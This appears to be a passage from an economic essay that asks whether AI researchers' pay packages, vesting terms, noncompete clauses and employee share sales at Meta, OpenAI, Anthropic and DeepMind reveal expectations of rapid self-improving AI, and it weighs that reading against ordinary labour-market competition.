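With investors this willing to pay for self-improving AI, on the competition reading we should expect a wave of such companies even if neither founders nor investors are sure the idea will work. GV is Alphabet's venture capital arm, so Alphabet has now backed both Recursive Superintelligence and Discovery Loop while continuing to develop Gemini. Spreading its investments this way makes sense if Alphabet doesn't know who will build RSI or when.

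## What the size of an offer shows

Employers decide how much to offer, so a very large offer is evidence about what the employer, rather than the employee, expects. The best-known offers are those Meta made in the summer of 2025, when it was hiring for a new lab to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. Offers of $100 million would make sense if Meta believed a few researchers could determine which company builds it first.

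### What Meta offered

The $100 million figure came from a competitor of Meta. Altman said on a podcast in June 2025 that Meta had made "giant offers to a lot of people on our team", with $100 million signing bonuses and more than that in yearly pay, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman says Meta is offering obscene $100M bonuses*. He could have heard this from his own staff. But as The Decoder (2025) points out, he may also have wanted to disrupt Meta's recruiting, since a researcher who has heard of $100 million offers may turn down a smaller one.

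WIRED then reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta was offering up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year, and had made at least ten such offers to OpenAI staff. OODA Loop's *Here's What Mark Zuckerberg Is Offering Top AI Talent* reproduces the main claims and the reply from Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone. Stone called the claims "untrue" and said people had misrepresented the size and structure of the packages, but he gave no figures.

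Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that some very high offers existed, but only for a few leaders, and that they combined several kinds of pay, according to The Decoder. Lucas Beyer, who had just moved from OpenAI to Meta, denied getting a $100 million signing bonus. Meta and its critics therefore disagree mainly about how many people received such offers and what the offers consisted of.

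Journalists also reported pay packages for individuals. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) and *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* collect these reports. The table lists them separately from Altman's claim and from what Meta has confirmed.

| Sum | Status | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million signing bonuses, plus more than that per year | Claimed; Meta disputes it | Altman |
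| Up to $300 million over four years | Reported; Meta disputes it | WIRED |
| $250 million over four years for Matt Deitke | Reported | *New York Times* |
| $200 million over several years for Ruoming Pang | Reported | Bloomberg |
| Up to $1.5 billion over at least six years for Andrew Tulloch | Reported; Meta called it "inaccurate and ridiculous" | *Wall Street Journal* |
| $20.4 billion in share-based pay for all staff in 2025 | Confirmed | Meta's accounts |
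| $7.7 billion in share-based pay for all staff, April to June 2026 | Confirmed | Meta's accounts |

The confirmed figures cover the whole company, but they put a rough limit on how many pay packages of the reported size Meta could have given. According to Meta (2026), share-based pay was $1.63 billion higher in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. If the whole increase had gone to 50 people, each would have received about $33 million that quarter, or $130 million a year. Meta had nearly 79,000 employees, and many outside this group presumably received more shares too. The accounts are therefore compatible with a few dozen such packages, but not with hundreds, at least if most of the pay was in shares.

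The best-sourced figures for 2026 show that pay kept rising. Meta's share-based pay between April and June was 58% higher than a year earlier, although the company had 1% fewer employees (Meta, 2026). In January, Meta said that employee pay would be the second-largest cause of higher costs that year, after infrastructure, because of its investment in technical staff. It didn't say how much of the extra pay would go to the superintelligence lab.

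### Zuckerberg's explanation

Statements by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, give some support to the view that large offers reflect expectations about takeoff. In a memo to staff on 30 June 2025, he wrote that "developing superintelligence is coming into sight" and that it would begin "a new era for humanity". Fortune's *Key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's memo on Meta's new superintelligence AI effort* (2025) prints the full text. In *Meta's AI Relativity Theory*, Siegler quotes at length from an interview two weeks later, in which Zuckerberg said Meta should act as if superintelligence would be ready in two to three years. Anyone who believed that, he said, would invest hundreds of billions of dollars and do "whatever it takes" to build the strongest team.

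But Zuckerberg said only that there was "a shot" at superintelligence on that schedule, and a company can rationally bet a lot of money on something it thinks unlikely. TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's David Cahn on the AI talent arms race* (2025) reports that Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, considered $5 billion for a team of 50 researchers, or $100 million each, rational if the prize is AGI. To use invented numbers, suppose that building superintelligence first would be worth $1 trillion to Meta, and that the team would raise Meta's chance of being first by ten percentage points if takeoff is near. The team is then worth $100 billion if takeoff is near, so $5 billion is a fair price if Zuckerberg thinks there is a 5% chance that it is. Someone who was sure takeoff was near would be willing to pay far more, but wouldn't have to unless another bidder did.

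Cahn also thinks the big technology companies' spending proves that they see AGI as something they must win. He is an investor whose firm backs AI start-ups, and he based this conclusion on the same offers everyone had heard about, so his view isn't separate evidence of what Meta's leaders believe. He also acknowledged that the bidding could keep itself going even if that belief was unfounded, because once one company sets a price, the others have to respond.

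Altman described the bet much as Zuckerberg did. He told CNBC in August 2025 that companies hoped a "medium-sized handful of people" could find the remaining ideas needed for superintelligence (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*). But in the same interview he guessed that many thousands of people could do this work, and said some companies had chosen to chase "a few shiny names". If he is right, Meta was partly paying for reputations. Altman had an obvious interest in making this claim, because many of the people Meta hired had just left OpenAI.

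Someone can also expect superintelligence without expecting takeoff. Zuckerberg came closest to describing takeoff in a late-July letter that reported "glimpses" of AI systems improving themselves, although he called the improvement slow for now (AdNews' *Mark Zuckerberg reports ‘glimpses’ of AI systems improving themselves* (2025)). His plans for the technology were less dramatic. He wanted to offer "personal superintelligence" through Meta's apps and smart glasses, and The Information, which conducted the July interview, noted that he was less interested in "grand problems" than the heads of other labs.

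### How a small improvement can pay for a large salary

In the same interview, Zuckerberg gave a second reason for the offers, which would hold even without takeoff. He said Meta's spending on recruiting was "still quite small compared to the overall investment" in data centres.

If a company spends C a year on computing power, and a researcher cuts the amount needed for the same work by a fraction g, the researcher saves the company g × C a year. Hiring them is worthwhile if their pay is below that. Meta's capital spending in 2025 was $72.2 billion. A researcher paid $25 million a year, or $100 million over four years, would pay for themselves by making that spending about 0.035% more productive.

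Some of Meta's capital spending goes to running Facebook and Instagram rather than to its AI researchers' work. The last column of the table therefore assumes, arbitrarily, that only a fifth of the spending supports that work.

| Pay per year | Equivalent package | Gain needed, all capital spending | Gain needed, one fifth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | $100 million over four years | 0.035% | 0.17% |
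| $75 million | $300 million over four years | 0.10% | 0.52% |
| $250 million | $1.5 billion over six years | 0.35% | 1.7% |

Even the largest package, whose size Meta disputes, would need a gain of less than 2%. One person could plausibly achieve that. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on the Chinese market, says that one complete training experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan, or even more than 100 million (about $14 million). A researcher who knows from experience that an approach will fail can save the company that much in an afternoon.

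The formula overstates a researcher's value because it should compare them with the next-best person the company could hire, who might have spotted the same mistake for a tenth of the pay. The gains needed to justify each researcher's pay also add up across a team. For Cahn's team of 50 to earn back $5 billion a year, they would together have to make all of Meta's 2025 capital spending about 7% more productive than a cheaper team would have. That is harder, but not absurd for a company whose last model had disappointed, since computing power spent on a model that few people want is largely wasted.

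*Why Meta Is Paying AI Engineers $100M* (Ng, 2025) makes the same point from experience. Andrew Ng, who led an early effort to scale up AI, used to divide his budget using spreadsheets that estimated how much a team would produce with a given number of employees and chips. He writes that a typical software start-up that doesn't train its own large models spends 70% to 80% of its money on salaries, whereas a company that trains such models spends most of its money on hardware. It can therefore pay its relatively few researchers extremely well without changing its total costs much. Ng compares this with Netflix, which expected to spend $18 billion on content in 2025 and could easily afford above-market salaries for its 14,000 employees. Very high pay at an AI lab therefore doesn't necessarily show that the lab expects takeoff.

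### Why the best-paid earn so much more

If small gains are worth so much, a slightly better researcher can earn many times what the others do. The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) that small differences in talent become large differences in income when one person's work can serve a very large market and several mediocre performers are a poor substitute for one excellent one. A training method that works 1% better can be applied to all of a company's chips, much as a singer's recording can reach millions of listeners.

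Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier estimated a similar effect for chief executives in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008). They ranked large American companies by size and assumed that the biggest hire the most talented executives. They estimated that replacing the 250th most talented chief executive with the most talented one would raise a company's value by only 0.016%, yet the top executive earns more than six times as much as the 250th. They also found that chief executives' pay rose about sixfold between 1980 and 2003, in line with the value of large companies. Their model could therefore explain the rise without assuming that executives had become more talented or important.

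In this model, a chief executive's pay depends on the size of other companies as well as the employer's. Pay doubles everywhere if every large company doubles, but if only one does, its chief executive's pay rises by about a quarter (the cube root of 2 is 1.26), because the other bidders can't offer more than before. If we substitute computing budgets for company size, we would expect researchers' pay to rise steeply in 2025 and 2026, when several companies were expanding their data centres at once.

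The comparison with chief executives is reasonable. *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers* reports that most of Meta's named senior officers have for years earned $20 million to nearly $24 million annually. A package of $100 million over four years would give a researcher about the same, at $25 million a year.

The growth of computing budgets doesn't explain why pay rose so suddenly, however. Ng writes that many people who trained AI models were already earning $5 million to $10 million a year before Meta's offers. A package of $300 million over four years is $75 million a year, or 7.5 to 15 times as much, while Meta's capital spending grew by only 84% between 2024 and 2025. A company should be willing to pay at most g × C, and in 2024 researchers were evidently getting much less than that. Something moved pay closer to that limit in the middle of 2025.

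The offers may have been so large because Zuckerberg's beliefs about superintelligence changed. That possibility is the best argument from the size of the offers that pay reveals what insiders expect. Another possible explanation is that one eager bidder pushed up pay across the market. Using their model, Gabaix and Landier calculate that if a tenth of companies decide to pay twice as much as their competitors for the same talent, everyone's pay doubles, because the other companies must match them or settle for someone less able. There are so few frontier labs that a single newcomer with Meta's budget could have had a similar effect.

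### Whether the hardware budget is itself a bet on takeoff

A supporter of the expectation reading can reply that g × C only moves the question from pay to hardware. Perhaps a company would spend $72 billion in a year only if it expected takeoff, and then the high salaries would still depend on that expectation.

At Meta this is probably true of some of the spending. Zuckerberg tied the hundreds of billions directly to his belief about superintelligence, and the company attributes the growth in its 2026 budget to the superintelligence lab as well as its main business. But Meta also has a reason to spend on AI for its advertising business. When its shares fell in October 2025 over its spending plans, the analyst Debra Aho Williamson said that 26% revenue growth made it clear that AI was working in Meta's advertising products (KPRC's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses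 for 2026* (2025)). Analysts told Fortune (2025) that investors saw superintelligence, if it came, mainly as a way to keep people on Meta's apps and sell more ads.

Meta also had reason to fear AI, as Ng points out, because it sells advertisements next to posts that its users write for free, and AI-generated material could draw people's attention elsewhere. By July 2025, investors thought the leading AI companies would eventually make hundreds of billions of dollars a year, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. A company could build enormous data centres for any of these reasons even if it expected AI to improve at a steady pace.

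The advertising explanation has become harder to defend since then. Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, and in the third quarter it spent $2.12 billion more cash than it brought in (EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026)). Its operating income fell by 37%, even though revenue rose by 26% (Meta, 2026). A company that was only improving its advertisements might have spent more cautiously, though technology companies have overspent for weaker reasons before.

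Even if the hardware budget is some evidence that Meta's leaders expect takeoff, the pay packages add very little to it, because a company with a budget that size would offer high pay whatever it expected. To use invented numbers again, an observer starts with a 20% probability that the leaders expect takeoff, and thinks the hardware budget is twice as likely if they do as if they don't. The budget raises the probability to 33%. If, given that budget, high pay is only 1.1 times as likely with the expectation as without it, the probability rises to about 35%. An observer who treated pay as independent of the hardware budget, and also gave it a ratio of 2, would reach 50% by counting much of the same evidence twice.

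Pay would be stronger evidence of what insiders expect if it rose faster than the hardware budget could explain. Across the company as a whole, it has risen more slowly. Share-based pay fell from about 43% of capital spending in 2024 to 28% in 2025 and 25% in the second quarter of 2026. These totals include tens of thousands of people who don't work on AI models, so they could hide a much steeper rise in top researchers' pay. The evidence available to outsiders for such a rise is the jump in mid-2025 at a single company.

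In China, pay has risen although some companies are losing interest in building frontier models. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports, citing the Chinese outlet Tech Planet, that packages for elite specialists have reached 20 million yuan, or $2.78 million. Recruiters told Tech Planet that fewer teams were still training their own general-purpose models and that only about a dozen companies could sustain heavy spending on it, while commercial uses of AI were booming. 华尔街见闻 gives a figure about five times as high, more than 100 million yuan a year for a few people at each lab. Both reports depend on recruiters and unnamed staff, so neither figure is strong evidence, but both describe a sharp rise in pay. The headhunter York estimates that only about 200 people in China can lead a large training effort, which would make them expensive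 whichever figure is right.

### Whose belief an offer reveals

Meta's offers are evidence about Meta's beliefs, and in 2025 Meta was not well placed to know whether takeoff was near. The people who knew most about the most advanced AI worked at the companies it was recruiting from. Meta's latest model, Llama 4, had performed worse than expected, and Meta had repeatedly delayed the largest version. Unlike its main competitors, it had not yet released a model that reasons step by step. It had also tried and failed to buy two AI start-ups.

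The offers may partly have been a way to get that view. Ng notes that a company hiring a key employee can gain insight into a competitor's technology, in addition to the work the person will do. 华尔街见闻 describes Chinese companies competing for the "recipes" in researchers' heads, such as how to mix the training data and which approaches have failed. A company that is behind can save more time and computing power with such knowledge than the leader can, so it has reason to bid more for the same person, whatever it thinks about takeoff.

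Meta also had to pay extra because it was behind. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted by Axios, reported that its "laggard history in generative AI" had made some recruits hesitate. Several OpenAI employees told WIRED that they thought they would have more impact by staying. Others would lose shares by leaving, and *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Meta's offers included compensation for that loss. If a researcher gives up $60 million in OpenAI shares for a $100 million package, they gain only $40 million, and the size of the package partly reflects how valuable OpenAI had become.

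The highest bid can also be a poor guide to what the industry as a whole believes. Suppose a researcher is worth $50 million to any of five labs, and each lab's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere from $10 million to $90 million. The highest of the five estimates will average about $77 million. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse, since the winning bidder tends to be the one who overestimated most. The offers that make the news come from the most optimistic company, which may be wrong. The other labs' lower bids would tell us more about what the industry believed, but nobody reports them.

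The optimism behind Meta's offers may have been largely Zuckerberg's own. Siegler points out that Zuckerberg controls Meta in a way that no one controls the other large listed technology companies, and wonders whether those companies' pay committees would have approved the same sums. Because Zuckerberg didn't need to persuade many people who disagreed with him, the offers are better evidence of his own view but worse evidence of any wider belief.

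Zuckerberg still held at least part of that view in June 2026, when he said that AI progress requires only "a dozen or a couple dozen people", according to The Executive Brief's *Zuckerberg says breakthroughs need a dozen elite AI researchers, not hundreds*. In his memo, he had aimed to reach the frontier in "the next year or so", and in October 2026 he announced that Meta had launched Muse Wonder, which he called its "first frontier model". If the model is as good as he says, the hiring got Meta roughly what a company that was behind would want. The two to three years he gave for superintelligence don't end until July 2028.

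### Offers that answer other offers

After Meta's hiring began, other labs raised pay to keep their staff. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote in a memo that he felt as if "someone has broken into our home and stolen something". *The first big winners in the race to create AI superintelligence* (Kopytoff, 2025) recounts that he promised to start "recalibrating comp" and to find creative ways to reward top staff. Bosworth had already accused Altman of making counter-offers while complaining about Meta's offers.

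When a lab matches a rival's offer, outsiders learn only that the lab values the researcher at that much or more. Suppose Meta offers a researcher $30 million a year. A lab that thinks she is worth $35 million because she improves its coding tools will match the offer. So will a lab that thinks she is worth $5 billion because takeoff is near and she may decide who wins. Both pay $30 million, so outsiders can't tell which belief led to the match. They would learn slightly more from a refusal, because the second lab would refuse only if it was short of cash or expected her to stay anyway.

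A lab may even match a bid that is higher than a researcher's work is worth to it if losing her would help a competitor. A Huxiu commentary argues that companies now set pay by asking how much they would lose if a rival took the person. Two labs that reason like this can push up each other's bids without any new information about AI.

Not all of the rise at OpenAI was a response to Meta, though. The company's share-based pay grew more than fivefold in the year before the hiring spree, to $4.4 billion, which was more than its revenue (*Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*). Insiders expecting takeoff could have contributed to that growth, but so could a larger staff and a rising share price, which makes the same number of shares cost more. The total doesn't show how much each contributed.

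Some insiders defend the sums without mentioning superintelligence. Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann confirmed that Meta was making large offers and called them fairly cheap compared with the value companies create, according to Huxiu. The economist Avi Goldfarb argued similarly in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley*. Meta's profit was $62.4 billion in 2024, so a person who could raise it by 10% would be underpaid at $100 million, and a rise of 0.16% would cover the cost. But he added that nobody yet knows how transformative AI will be, or whether one company will take most of the market, so it isn't obvious whether these researchers are overpaid or underpaid.

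## What vesting and contract length show

A researcher who expects takeoff has to guess how long human research will be worth paying for, and so does a lab hiring her. Two researchers who guess differently might both accept $100 million, but the one who expects takeoff sooner should care more about getting the money early. The payment schedule might therefore reveal expectations that the total doesn't.

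### Why takeoff could raise or lower pay

If AI will soon do the research, long and expensive contracts for human researchers look irrational. In July 2025, Zuckerberg forecast superintelligence in two to three years. A four-year package starting then would outlast that forecast by at least a year, and a six-year package by at least three. A sceptic could say that Meta's offers are inconsistent with its chief executive's forecast, because nobody who expected AI to outperform researchers by 2028 would promise to pay researchers until 2031.

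But if the last years of human research decide who wins, pay should peak just before AI replaces the researchers. Axios' *Wizards, not workers, win AI's talent lottery* (2025) reports that AI leaders keep raising their offers because they believe whoever wins the race to superintelligence will dominate the world. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) reads Anthropic's stock market filing similarly. In his summary, the company's core plan is to "close the loop" of AI improving AI, and it says it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

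Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher's ordinary work is worth $10 million a year to a lab. If people go on doing research for another ten years, her work is worth $100 million. If AI takes over the research after two years, her ordinary work is worth only $20 million, but she may also raise the lab's chance of winning the race. If winning is worth $100 billion, she has to raise that chance by 0.08 percentage points to make up the $80 million difference. A lab that thinks she would raise it by 0.2 points should pay her more if it expects takeoff, and a lab that thinks she would raise it by 0.02 points should pay her less. An outsider who doesn't know which a lab believes can't tell whether high pay is evidence that the lab expects takeoff or evidence that it doesn't.

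Rising pay is just as ambiguous, because the rise before a peak looks like ordinary growth until the peak has passed. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) reports that pay for AI and machine learning engineers rose by more than 30% in a year. Walker works at Carta, a company that collects data on private companies' shares. Pay would rise shortly before automation if the last years of human research were especially valuable, but it would also rise if engineers were scarce.

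### What a four-year package is worth to someone who expects to be replaced

Say a lab offers a researcher $25 million a year for four years, or $100 million in total, and will stop paying if AI replaces her. She thinks this could happen at any time, at a constant rate of 0.5 a year, so that on average she would be replaced after two years. Her chance of still having the job after t years is e^(−0.5t), which is 61% after one year, 37% after two and 14% after four. If she weights each payment by her chance of still being there to receive it, the expected value of the package, in millions of dollars, is

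25 × (1 − e^−2) / 0.5 ≈ 43

Ignoring interest, tax and the chance of finding other work, she should prefer $50 million now to the $100 million package. A colleague who puts the rate at 0.05 a year values the package at about $91 million and should turn down the $50 million. The choice separates the two researchers much as Spence's education requirement separates his two groups of applicants. If outsiders could see both options, the choice would be good evidence of what each researcher expects, but they usually hear only about the accepted offer, if they hear about it at all.

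Even somebody who saw both options could misread the choice, because other risks lower the value of the package in the same way as the risk of replacement by AI. A third researcher might be sure that AI will never replace her, but expect to leave for ordinary reasons at a rate of 0.2 a year, about the rate at which OpenAI has lost recent hires. She might also discount future payments at a rate of 0.3 a year, because they come in shares that may fall. Her rates add up to 0.5, so she values the package at $43 million too. A discount of 0.3 is steep, but the chipmaker Nvidia's shares were more than 30% below their October peak in early December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia issuing one-time stock grants in effort to avert employee departures* (2026).

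The same calculation weakens the sceptic's argument about Meta. If a lab expects to replace the researcher at a rate of 0.5 a year, and can stop paying when it does, it also expects to spend only $43 million of the $100 million. American employers can usually dismiss staff at any time, and staff who leave generally lose their unvested shares. Unless a contract guarantees the later payments, a lab that expects takeoff can offer four or six years of pay without expecting to pay most of it.

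### The narrowing window

Axios found that some researchers think they have less and less time to earn a premium before AI does more of their work. This is direct evidence of a motive that outsiders would otherwise have to guess from job moves.

These researchers don't necessarily expect takeoff soon, though. Someone who expects to be replaced after ten years on average (a rate of 0.1 a year) values the four-year package at about $82 million, so they should still take $85 million today. The premium could also disappear without any automation if enough other people learned to do the work.

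Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, told Axios that engineers with successful careers often ask, "What if that changes?", especially if they get a lot of their pay in shares. They may be thinking about automation, but anyone with most of their wealth in one company has good reason to want cash. Axios pointed out in 2025 that many of Meta's packages consisted largely of stock options, which could lose most of their value if Meta's share price fell.

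Staff at private companies may have to wait for cash even after their shares vest. In December 2024, SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of shares from OpenAI's current and former staff, but only people who had received their stock units more than two years earlier could sell, according to Fortune (2024). An employee who joined in early 2023 would have had vested shares under an ordinary schedule but couldn't have sold them in that sale. A researcher who had to wait that long might well ask a new employer for cash, whatever she thought about takeoff.

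### How quickly labs pay

OpenAI and Meta both made unusually quick payments in 2025. The day before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, Altman told staff about a "special one-time award" for roughly 1,000 of them, about a third of the company. TechBriefly (2025) reports that OpenAI would pay it quarterly over two years, and that employees could choose shares, cash or a mixture. Top researchers would get several million dollars and engineers hundreds of thousands, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Announces Quarterly Bonuses To 1,000 Employees Amid GPT-5 Rollout*.

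Meta's largest reported packages lasted longer but paid a lot at the start. According to The Decoder, more than a third of the money in the disputed $300 million packages could come in the first year, partly in shares that vested immediately. Matt Deitke could have received up to $100 million of his $250 million in the first year, according to a *New York Times* report that Asianet Newsable summarises.

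The table shows what percentage of the promised total a researcher would expect to receive under each schedule if they thought payments would stop at a rate of 0.1 or 0.5 a year. For simplicity, the calculation treats instalments as a steady flow.

| Schedule | Example | Rate of 0.1 a year | Rate of 0.5 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over two years | OpenAI's special awards | 91% | 63% |
| A third at once, the rest over years two to four | Meta's largest reported packages | 85% | 54% |
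| Evenly over four years | Common in the technology industry | 82% | 43% |
| Evenly over six years | A six-year package | 75% | 32% |

A researcher at the higher rate gains much more from a short schedule, so the quick payments are consistent with staff expecting AI to replace them soon. OpenAI's awards run out in August 2027, seven months before its target date for a fully automated research system, and the two dates could be related.

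But Nvidia recently chose the same two-year term for a more ordinary reason. In December 2026 it gave some employees one-time share awards that vest over two years. 凤凰网's *英伟达据悉向部分员工发放一次性股票奖励* (2026) reports that Nvidia also brought forward another award from March 2027 to December 2026, and attributes both steps to the fall in the share price and the risk that staff would leave. Quartz reports that Nvidia's special award in 2024 vested over four years, so the company shortened the schedule when the falling share price gave employees a new reason to leave.

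Meta was also trying to hire OpenAI's employees. Altman cited "movement in the market", and HR Grapevine (2025) also reports that the awards followed Meta's recruiting campaign. An employer that fears losing people this year gets little benefit from promising them money in year four. The awards also went to engineers working on OpenAI's products, who are less obvious people to pay if a lab is trying to win a final research race. Competition for staff is therefore enough to explain the two-year term, though some recipients may also have wanted the money early because of AI.

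A long pay package doesn't show that anyone expects to work for its full term. Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, a six-year package that could have reached $1.5 billion only with top bonuses and extraordinary growth in the share price, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass*. He turned the offer down, joined Meta some months later, and has since left, according to Calcalist. Outsiders don't know what terms he accepted, but his second spell at Meta was far shorter than six years.

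### How long new staff wait for their first shares

OpenAI has also changed how soon new staff start to own shares. They once had to work there for twelve months, as is usual in the industry. OpenAI cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and abolished it that December (Nusca, 2025, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*). Musk's xAI made a similar change in the summer of 2025.

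The wait makes only a modest difference even to someone who expects to be replaced soon. For the researcher who puts the rate at 0.5 a year, a twelve-month wait lowers the value of the $100 million package from about $43 million to $39 million, and a six-month wait lowers it to $42 million. For her colleague at 0.05 a year, the twelve-month wait lowers the value by less than $1 million. Both would welcome a shorter wait, so a lab that offers one could appeal to either of them.

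OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, told staff that the change was meant to encourage new employees to take risks, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Nusca adds that OpenAI didn't want them to fear losing their jobs before they received any shares. This stated reason had nothing to do with automation, and someone whose ambitious experiment fails in their first few months might reasonably have that fear at any company.

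People who study pay gave a different explanation. Zaheer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of the pay-tracking site Levels.fyi, told HR Grapevine that companies drop the first-year wait when they need "to be more competitive". Walker thinks OpenAI would rather see a good recruit leave after six months with a large sum than fail to hire them.

A lab that expected takeoff would have a reason to keep the wait before vesting, since it discourages people from leaving in the months that might matter most. But the lab would also have a reason to drop the wait, to recruit more of the best people in time. The change, like the size of pay, therefore doesn't clearly show whether a lab expects takeoff.

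Anthropic's rule gives some further evidence for the competition reading. Coxon told Axios in September 2026 that staff there have to wait six months. Anthropic's senior staff talk openly about how dangerous they think AI will soon become, and Mowshowitz describes closing the loop as the company's core plan. If short waits reflected a strong expectation of takeoff, we'd therefore expect Anthropic's to be at least as short as OpenAI's. Recruitment explains Anthropic's longer wait more easily. Anthropic was losing far fewer people than OpenAI relative to its hiring, so it had less need to improve its terms. But this compares only two companies, and they differ in many other ways.

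### Paying people not to work

Google DeepMind has also tried to keep staff away from competitors, using noncompete clauses. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes contracts that stop some staff, especially those on key projects such as Gemini, from joining a rival for months after they leave. Some senior researchers have to spend a full year on paid "garden leave". Google defended the terms as standard.

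Someone who expects AI to replace her at a rate of 0.5 a year puts the chance of being replaced before a year's leave ends at 39%. She should dislike the clause much more than a colleague who expects a long career, even though she is paid during the leave. But the colleague also has reason to object, because a year away from a fast-moving field would leave the colleague's skills out of date.

Delaying a researcher's move could be worth paying for with or without takeoff. If the time horizons METR measures keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold in a year, and much of what a researcher knows about Gemini will be out of date by the time she starts her new job. Hedge funds pay departing traders to stay at home for similar reasons. The one-year maximum may reflect English law rather than a forecast about AI, because DeepMind is based in London and English courts are often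 reluctant to enforce longer bans.

DeepMind's non-compete clauses didn't stop people from moving to rivals. Of those who left in the year before August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Zeki's figures in Fortune (2026). However, DeepMind employs some people in California, where the law makes most non-competes void, so some of these leavers were probably free to join a competitor straight away.

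## What employees' decisions to keep or sell shares show

Employees who get a chance to sell their vested shares can keep them or take the money. Keeping them looks like a bet on the company by someone who may have seen its unreleased models. Because employees make this choice themselves, it could be better evidence of what they expect than pay and vesting schedules, which employers largely set.

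Since October 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have completed three large sales in which staff could sell shares at a fixed price.

| Sale | Buyer | Valuation | Amount sold | Later valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Outside investors | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | $852 billion in March 2026 |
| Anthropic, spring 2026 | Outside investors | $350 billion | Less than $6 billion | $965 billion in May 2026 |
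| OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI | $852 billion | About $7 billion | $1.25 trillion in November 2026 |

On paper, everyone who sold would have done better to wait a few months.

### OpenAI's "vote of confidence"

In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares, though the company would have allowed more than $10 billion, according to Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk’s SpaceX* (2025). CNBC put the limit at $10.3 billion, in a report that Newsio's *OpenAI wraps $6.6 billion share sale at $500 billion valuation* (2025) reproduces. People close to the sale presented employees selling less than the limit as good news.

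Bloomberg's unnamed source said the shortfall could mean staff were confident in the "long-term viability of the business". CNBC's unnamed source said people inside OpenAI saw it as a "vote of confidence". The two sources may be the same person, and anyone close to OpenAI had an interest in making the sale look good. Even if the sources were right, an employee can think a business is viable without expecting takeoff.

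Staff sales fell short of the limit only because OpenAI had raised it. Employees sold 64% of the final limit, which was 110% of the $6 billion OpenAI originally planned. If OpenAI had kept to that plan, the same employees would have filled the sale, and outsiders might have concluded that they were eager to sell. Some staff may also have needed cash less than usual, because SoftBank had recently bought another $1 billion of employee shares, according to a Bloomberg story in Fortune (2025).

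### What the $30 million cap hides

The *Wall Street Journal* later found that more than 600 people had sold shares and that about 75 of them had sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Those 75 people sold about $2.25 billion in shares, a third of the total.

Outsiders can't tell how much more these people would have sold without the cap. Someone with $200 million of shares would have sold $30 million whether they wanted to sell a sixth of them or all of them. The unsold part of the $10.3 billion is about $49 million for each of the 75. If each had wanted to sell that much more, and the rules had allowed it, there would have been no shortfall to interpret.

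Some employees wanted to part with more shares than the cap allowed them to sell. The *Journal* reported that some who reached the cap put remaining shares into donor-advised funds, according to Tech Brew. These charitable accounts give the donor a tax deduction and avoid capital gains tax.

The cap had been $10 million until that autumn. The *Journal* reported that investors asked for the increase, and Moneywise, citing the same report, says the old limit had frustrated top researchers and engineers. Under the old cap, the 75 could have sold at most $750 million together, and the whole sale would have come to at most $5.1 billion. Insiders could then have cited an even larger shortfall as a sign of confidence, although nobody's expectations would have been different.

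The other sellers, at least 525 people, sold an average of about $8 million or less. The cap mostly didn't restrict them, so their choices are a better guide to how much they wanted to sell. But the totals don't show what fraction of their holdings they sold, and $8 million might be nearly everything one person owned but a twentieth of another person's stake.

Most of OpenAI's staff probably couldn't sell, because only people who had held their shares for two years were eligible. If the whole company grew at 97% a year, as Zeki estimates its research and engineering staff did, no more than about a quarter of employees had been there for two years. The sale therefore can't be used to infer what newer employees expected, including those hired to work on OpenAI's newest models.

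### Anthropic's staff hold on

Anthropic's share sale in spring 2026 looks like better evidence that staff knew something. Bloomberg reported the plan on 4 February, with a valuation of at least $350 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation*, 2026). The sale opened later that month, and Bloomberg expected it to reach $5 billion to $6 billion (Gülen, *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation*, 2026). By 10 April it had closed below $6 billion because staff offered fewer shares than investors wanted, and some investors couldn't spend all the money they had set aside (Drecksler, *Anthropic closes tender offer below its $6B target as employees hold shares*, 2026).

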